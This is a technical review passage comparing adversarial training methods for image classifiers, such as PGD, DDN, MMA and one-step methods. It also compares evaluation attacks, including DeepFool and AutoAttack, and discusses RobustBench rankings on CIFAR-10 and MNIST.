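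### Recent one-step methods

In 2026, researchers were still testing per-example budgets, particularly in one-step training, where a badly chosen perturbation can cause catastrophic overfitting. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first tested which images cause this overfitting. The researchers divided each CIFAR-10 batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class, then doubled the budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. The network tolerated the larger budget on high-confidence images, but catastrophic overfitting was more likely when the larger budget was used on low-confidence images, most of which the network already misclassified.

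In a finer test, each batch of 128 images was split into 32 groups of four. Reducing the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 for only the four images in each batch that the model was least confident about raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.5 points. This is direct evidence that strong attacks on the hardest images can do harm, at least in one-step training.

Their full method ranks the images in each batch by confidence and gives more confident images larger budgets, from 4/255 to 12/255. (The paper says ranks run from most to least confident, which would make its formula do the reverse, but the written description and the experiments make the intention clear.) With the published settings, about eight images per batch get the smallest budget, about eight get the largest, and the other 112 or so keep the usual 8/255. The method therefore changes the budget for only about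 one image in eight.

Confidence takes much less computation to measure than distance to the boundary, but it reflects that distance only indirectly. Xu and colleagues point out that a larger gap between the class scores doesn't necessarily mean a larger distance, because the scores may also change faster as the image changes.

Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 110 epochs and compared their method with 13 other one-step or low-cost methods. Their network was 60.4% accurate under ten-step PGD, compared with 56.4% for TDAT, the shared-budget method they based their analysis on. Under AutoAttack, both were 48.1% accurate. Ten-step PGD evidently missed errors that AutoAttack found, so the four-point gain isn't a real improvement in robustness.

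Less than half of that gain came from the individual budgets. The method also changes the training labels and adds a penalty to keep predictions stable. When the researchers removed only the individual budgets, accuracy at the best epoch fell by 0.9 points under PGD, 0.3 points under C&W, and 1 point on clean images. By the final epoch, the version without individual budgets matched the full method under PGD but was still more than a point less accurate on clean images.

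Methods that adapt the size of the attack step but keep one maximum budget have had similar results. ATAS, introduced in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, uses a smaller step for images with large loss gradients. *SORA* (2026) compares a newer adaptive-step method with ATAS and with N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds random noise to each image before the attack. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images and under ten-step PGD for three training budgets.

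| Method | 8/255, clean / PGD | 12/255, clean / PGD | 16/255, clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 87.3% / 41.9% | 86.9% / 12.1% | 83.9% / 8.9% |
| N-FGSM | 79.1% / 48.7% | 69.4% / 37.5% | 61.2% / 29.2% |
| SORA | 79.9% / 48.6% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 27.1% |

ATAS fits the step size to each image, but at the larger budgets its robustness still collapsed and varied widely between runs. The newer adaptive method avoided the collapse, but so did N-FGSM with a fixed step size. At 16/255, the adaptive method was 6.5 points more accurate than N-FGSM on clean images and about two points less accurate under attack.

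## Which kind of training holds up better under the same strong attacks?

Minimal-perturbation training does about as well as PGD training when both are tested with the same strong attacks in the same norm. On the standard ℓ2 test for CIFAR-10, its networks score one to three percentage points below comparable PGD networks, but sometimes do better at larger budgets. In the ℓ∞ norm, the evidence favours fixed-budget training.

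### DeepFool as a judge

A network's score depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Rony and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and MNIST networks at 1.5. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if all three attacks fail on it.

| Network | DeepFool | C&W | DDN | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 38.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ PGD training | 64.7% | 57.1% | 56.9% | 56.1% |
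| CIFAR-10, DDN training | 69.9% | 67.9% | 68.0% | 67.6% |
| MNIST, undefended | 81.8% | 42.1% | 45.2% | 40.8% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ PGD training | 93.1% | 73.0% | 69.9% | 67.3% |
| MNIST, DDN training | 92.7% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 87.2% |

The undefended CIFAR-10 network resists attack on almost none of the images, but DeepFool alone fails on more than a third of them. DeepFool overestimates robustness much less on the robust networks, so it understates the benefit of training on CIFAR-10. DDN training gains 32 points when measured with DeepFool alone and 67 when measured with all three attacks. On MNIST, the PGD network again scores higher under DeepFool than the DDN network, which is more robust.

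The error can also go the other way. On the small networks that Yan and colleagues fine-tuned, the gains measured with DeepFool were larger than those measured with C&W. So a result measured only with DeepFool could be too high or too low.

The main reason to test with several attacks is that even the stronger ones miss some errors. On the MNIST PGD network, accuracy is 69.9% under DDN alone but falls to 67.3% when the other two attacks are added, because they succeed on some images where DDN fails.

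### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and colleagues chose AutoAttack for their public ranking, RobustBench, because it combines different kinds of attack and has no settings to tune. It runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that have survived so far:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to raise the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. The same attack with another loss, the difference of logits ratio.
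3. FAB, the minimal-perturbation attack related to DeepFool, aimed at chosen wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that needs only the network's outputs and no gradients.

The loss in the second attack is based on the correct class's score minus the highest wrong-class score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 3 and the others score 2 and 1, this ratio is 0.5 and the cross-entropy is 0.41. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the decision boundary and the ratio unchanged, but the cross-entropy falls to about 0.00005 and its gradient almost disappears. An attack that uses the cross-entropy can therefore fail against a network with very large scores even if the network is no more robust.

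Square Attack also serves as a check on the other three. An attack without gradients should rarely succeed where gradient attacks fail, so AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points. This happened with the k-winners-take-all defence, whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.4% by running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one.

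AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so the ranking also records any lower score that other attacks achieve. One network with a differential-equation layer scored 71.3% under AutoAttack but 64.2% once researchers added attacks designed against the network it was built from. Croce and colleagues exclude some designs, such as networks that make random choices, because no standard attack tests them reliably.

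Switching to AutoAttack reversed a published ranking that favored MMA training. Ding and colleagues tested their MMA-32 network and Mądry's PGD network with a large set of PGD attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. MMA-32 had the higher accuracy, 47.2% against 44.7%. Under AutoAttack, MMA-32 scores 41.4% and the PGD network 44.0%.

The original tests already contained a hint of this. MMA-32 had 50.2% accuracy under PGD attacks made directly against it, but adding examples made against other networks lowered that to 47.2%. Direct attacks should be the strongest, but these evidently missed some of the network's errors. The added examples made almost no difference for Mądry's network.

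### The ℓ∞ ranking at 8/255

The table shows CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench as of April 2026. The second number in each WRN name is the network's width.

| Training | Network | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | WRN-28-4 | none | 84.4% | 41.4% |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| PGD, training stopped early | WRN-34-20 | none | 85.3% | 53.4% |
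| Friendly training | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.5% | 53.5% |
| DyART | WRN-28-10 | 10 million synthetic | 93.7% | 63.9% |
| Highest-ranked network | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

TRADES and friendly training are the easiest pair to compare, because they used the same network design and no extra images. They differ by 0.4 points, or 43 of the 10,000 test images, so they are effectively tied. The friendly network's clean accuracy suggests that it is the version combined with TRADES. If so, stopping the attack early made little difference to TRADES.

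The early-stopped PGD network comes from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Its training stops before its robustness on new images declines, but the attack runs in full. This network is about nine points more robust than Mądry's, which was also trained with PGD, but it is twice as wide. Three other methods on the list have entries at both widths, and their wider networks are only 0.7 to 0.8 points more robust. Width therefore probably accounts for less than a point of the difference, and most of the rest presumably comes from when training stopped and how the researchers set it up.

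Neither TRADES nor friendly training has a clear advantage over PGD training with early stopping, so a claim that a new method beats PGD training is weaker if it rests on beating Mądry's 2017 network.

MMA's low score is harder to interpret because its network is the smallest, with about 6 million parameters to a WRN-34-10's 46 million or so. Ding and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-4 with PGD at 8/255, and it scored 46.5% in their tests, slightly below MMA-32. If AutoAttack lowered that score by as little as it lowered Mądry's, the PGD network would be about four points ahead of MMA. Nobody seems to have published that test, but the evidence suggests ordinary PGD training is better than MMA training at this budget.

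DyART's lead of nearly 11 points over TRADES is weak evidence that using individual margins helps, because extra images alone can add almost nine points. Two models with the same WRN-70-16 design in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) scored 57.1% without extra training images and 65.9% with them.

The models most comparable to DyART are other WRN-28-10 networks trained on synthetic images. One from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) scored 67.3% under attack, 3.4 points more than DyART, but it had twice as many synthetic images. DyART had higher clean accuracy, 93.7% against 92.4%, and no other adversarially trained WRN-28-10 on the list matches it. This fits the pattern in the original papers, where methods that treat images individually improve clean accuracy more reliably than robustness.

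HAT, which tries to prevent excessive margins, has a better-matched rival in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Both used a million synthetic images on the same two network designs:

| Network | HAT, clean / AutoAttack | Rival, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 88.2% / 61.0% | 87.3% / 60.7% |
| 18-layer residual network | 86.9% / 57.1% | 83.5% / 56.7% |

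HAT's clean accuracy is higher on both networks, and its robustness is about the same. These results support the original claim about HAT, although other training settings may have differed.

### How much difference the training norm makes

On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained with DDN scored 11.5 points higher than one trained with PGD, but the PGD network was trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

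Tests by Scionis and colleagues show how much the training norm can affect robustness. They included two pairs of networks, each with one network trained using the ℓ2 norm and one using ℓ∞. In the pair from the robustness library, which trains with PGD, the ℓ2 network was 70.3% accurate under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and the ℓ∞ network was 59.3% accurate. In the pair trained with HAT, the ℓ2 network scored 77.1% and the ℓ∞ network 65.7%.

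Training in the same norm as the test therefore added about 11 points in both cases, almost exactly DDN's published lead over PGD. The matching norm could explain that whole lead, even if minimal examples gave no advantage.

### The ℓ2 ranking at 0.5

Croce and colleagues list four suitable ℓ2 networks for CIFAR-10, all trained without extra images. Two used minimal-perturbation methods and two used PGD:

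| Training | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | WRN-28-4 | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| DDN | WRN-28-10 | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| PGD, training stopped early | 18-layer residual network | 88.7% | 67.7% |
| PGD, robustness library | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 69.2% |

Both PGD networks are more robust than both minimal-perturbation networks. DDN's WRN-28-10 has about three times as many parameters as the 18-layer PGD network, so size doesn't explain its lower robustness. Size could explain part of the gap for MMA. The robustness library's PGD network is also more accurate on clean images than the other three, so its robustness isn't the result of giving up clean accuracy.

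The gaps are small, though. The early-stopped PGD network resists attack on 124 more of the 10,000 test images than the DDN network, only a little more than chance variation in the images might produce. The robustness library's lead of 280 images is harder to attribute to that variation, but each score still comes from a single network.

The SDF-trained network scored 68.1% on 1,000 test images, close to the two PGD networks, so it doesn't clearly change the conclusion. Neither ranking includes a network trained on DeepFool examples, so the DDN, MMA and SDF networks are the best available substitutes.

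### Comparing networks with similar clean accuracy

Ding and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training PGD and MMA networks in the ℓ2 norm with the same WRN-28-4 design, training schedule and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). They also ran the same tests on the published DDN network. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at four ℓ2 budgets.

| Training | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
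|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.5 | 89.1% | 65.6% | 33.2% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| DDN, cap of 1 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 39.0% | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| MMA, d_max = 1, run A | 88.0% | 66.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% | 4.7% |
| MMA, d_max = 1, run B | 88.9% | 66.8% | 37.2% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| MMA, d_max = 2 | 84.2% | 65.9% | 45.7% | 27.4% | 14.2% |
| PGD, ε = 1 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 46.1% | 26.1% | 11.9% |
| MMA, d_max = 3 | 82.1% | 64.2% | 46.4% | 30.2% | 17.9% |
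| PGD, ε = 1.5 | 75.8% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 33.7% | 20.1% |

These tests used PGD attacks, which had overestimated MMA's robustness in the ℓ∞ norm. In the ℓ2 norm they seem reliable, at least at a budget of 0.5, where AutoAttack lowered the scores of the DDN network and run A of MMA by less than 0.1 points each. The figures at the largest budgets are less certain, especially for MMA with d_max = 3.

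Among networks with about 89% clean accuracy, the minimal-perturbation methods do better. Run B of MMA beats PGD by only 1.2 points at a test budget of 0.5, but by four points at 1.0 and more than four at 1.5. The networks are the same size and have almost the same clean accuracy, so this comparison is the best evidence for minimal-perturbation training.

MMA's advantage mostly disappears when the PGD network is trained with a budget of 1. That network and MMA with d_max = 2 differ by at most two and a half points at every budget in the table. The C&W attack also gave similar results for the two, with a median perturbation of 0.91 for the PGD network and 0.92 for the MMA network. Ding and colleagues themselves conclude that PGD can match MMA on CIFAR-10 if its budget is chosen carefully.

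DDN training also looks less impressive when compared with ℓ2 PGD training. Against the PGD network with equal clean accuracy, the DDN network leads by 0.9 points instead of 11.5 at a test budget of 0.5. At 1.0 it leads by 5.8 points, but it is a much larger network. Against the PGD network trained at a budget of 1, which equals DDN's cap, the DDN network is 7.1 points worse at a test budget of 1.0 but 5.8 points better on clean images, so neither is better overall.

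Ding and colleagues treat DDN training as a form of MMA training, and the two methods produce very similar scores when MMA's d_max is 1. Here, a minimal-perturbation method's cap seems to matter more than the attack it uses to find the decision boundary.

MMA did better than PGD training on MNIST. With d_max = 4, it reached 98.7% clean accuracy and 39.3% accuracy under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 3. PGD trained at a budget of 2 had the same clean accuracy but scored only 14.2% under those attacks. Raising PGD's training budget to 3 increased that score to 38.9% but reduced clean accuracy to 97.1%. The C&W attack also needed larger perturbations on average to fool the MMA network (2.67) than the two PGD networks (2.32 and 2.54).

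DDN's advantage on MNIST also shrinks when both networks are trained in the same norm. At a budget of 2, the DDN network was 36 points ahead of Mądry's ℓ∞ network in the original tests. It is only five points ahead of a network that Ding and colleagues trained with ℓ2 PGD at that budget, and the DDN network is somewhat larger.

### Training settings can outweigh the method

Many of these differences are smaller than the effect of changing an ordinary training setting. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay can change robust accuracy by more than 7%. The AutoAttack scores of the four ℓ2 networks span only about three points.

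Separate teams trained the DDN and PGD networks compared on RobustBench, and the comparison doesn't control for their different designs, schedules and stopping rules. A better schedule might have put DDN ahead, but better settings might equally have helped the PGD networks.

Ding and colleagues' comparison of PGD and MMA is much less exposed to the problem. They used a weight decay of 0.0002 for both methods and selected each network from the point in training where its average margin on held-out images was largest. This rule may slightly favor MMA, which aims to increase the average margin. They also trained each MMA network twice with different random starting weights. The two runs with d_max = 1 differed by 0.6 points at a budget of 0.5, so a difference of that size between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

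However, a shared setting may not suit both methods equally well, since the best weight decay for PGD might differ from the best for MMA. A stronger test would tune each method separately with the same amount of computation, then train several networks with the best settings.

### One budget or the whole curve?

A test at one budget can favour networks trained at that budget. This is a reasonable objection to using RobustBench to judge minimal-perturbation methods, which try to widen margins without aiming at a particular budget. In Ding and colleagues' results, MMA with d_max = 1 beats PGD trained at 0.5 by only about a point when tested at 0.5, but by more at 1.0 and 1.5.

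Averaging over many budgets favors networks that give up clean accuracy for large margins. PGD trained at 2.5 averages 36.1% across five ℓ2 budgets from 0.5 to 2.5, one of the highest averages in the study, but it misclassifies more than a third of clean images. Including clean accuracy in the average gives a more balanced result. MMA with d_max = 3 then scores 41.6% and PGD trained at 1.5 scores 41.8%, but the MMA network is six points more accurate on clean images, so a user who expects few attacks would probably prefer it.

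Scionis and colleagues measured whole robustness–perturbation curves to avoid choosing a budget. They combined several minimal-perturbation attacks and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They built the combination from scratch, repeatedly adding either a new attack or more steps for an existing one, whichever improved the curve most for the computation required. DDN was a candidate, but the final ℓ2 combination didn't include it. DeepFool wasn't a candidate.

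The largest combination used up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. In the ℓ2 norm, it was at least as strong as AutoAttack at the standard budget on all 13 networks set aside for testing. In the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

The new attacks also serve as a check on the ℓ2 ranking. The robustness library's ℓ2 network kept 70.4% accuracy under the combination and 70.3% under AutoAttack, and the ℓ2 HAT network kept 77.1% under both. On CIFAR-10, the combination outperformed AutoAttack mostly on networks trained in the ℓ∞ norm. AutoAttack's ℓ2 scores for networks trained in the ℓ2 norm are therefore probably close to what stronger current attacks would give.

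Scionis and colleagues rank networks by dividing the area under each network's curve by the area under an ideal curve. For each image, the ideal curve uses the largest margin that any network in the collection achieves. A network would score 100% only if it had the largest margin on every image.

Comparing networks over the whole curve instead of at one perturbation size can change their order. In the ℓ∞ norm, a network by Gowal and colleagues was 66.5% accurate at 8/255, slightly behind two others at 67.8%. Over the whole curve, it came first with 87.7%, about four points ahead of both.

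Ranking networks over the whole curve doesn't always favour margin-based methods, though. A network listed under Xu's name, almost certainly DyART, ranked fourth among the 20 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 but fifth over the whole curve. DyART stops widening margins at 16/255, so a measure that also rewards margins beyond that may not suit it.

The scores also depend on which networks are in the collection. The attacks all rely on gradients, so they could miss errors in a network with misleading gradients. More importantly for this question, the collection contains no network trained with DDN, SDF or MMA. Ding and colleagues' tests at five budgets are still the closest to a comparison of minimal and fixed-budget training across the whole range of budgets in one norm.

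Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the standard ℓ∞ budget is too large to be realistic. They trained a simple detector to recognise attacked images from their frequency patterns. On CIFAR-10, it caught every AutoAttack example at 8/255 but missed 53% of DeepFool's examples and 43% of C&W's. If a system can reject attacked images, small perturbations may be the greater danger, and robustness to them matters more than a score at 8/255.

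However, Lorenz and colleagues attacked only undefended networks, where DeepFool needs to change an image very little. Against a robust network it would need larger changes, which might be easier to detect. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to avoid it. The experiment is a good reason to test at smaller budgets too, but it doesn't show that minimal-perturbation training would do better at those budgets. In Ding and colleagues' ℓ2 tests, minimal-perturbation training had its clearest advantage over PGD training at the larger budgets.
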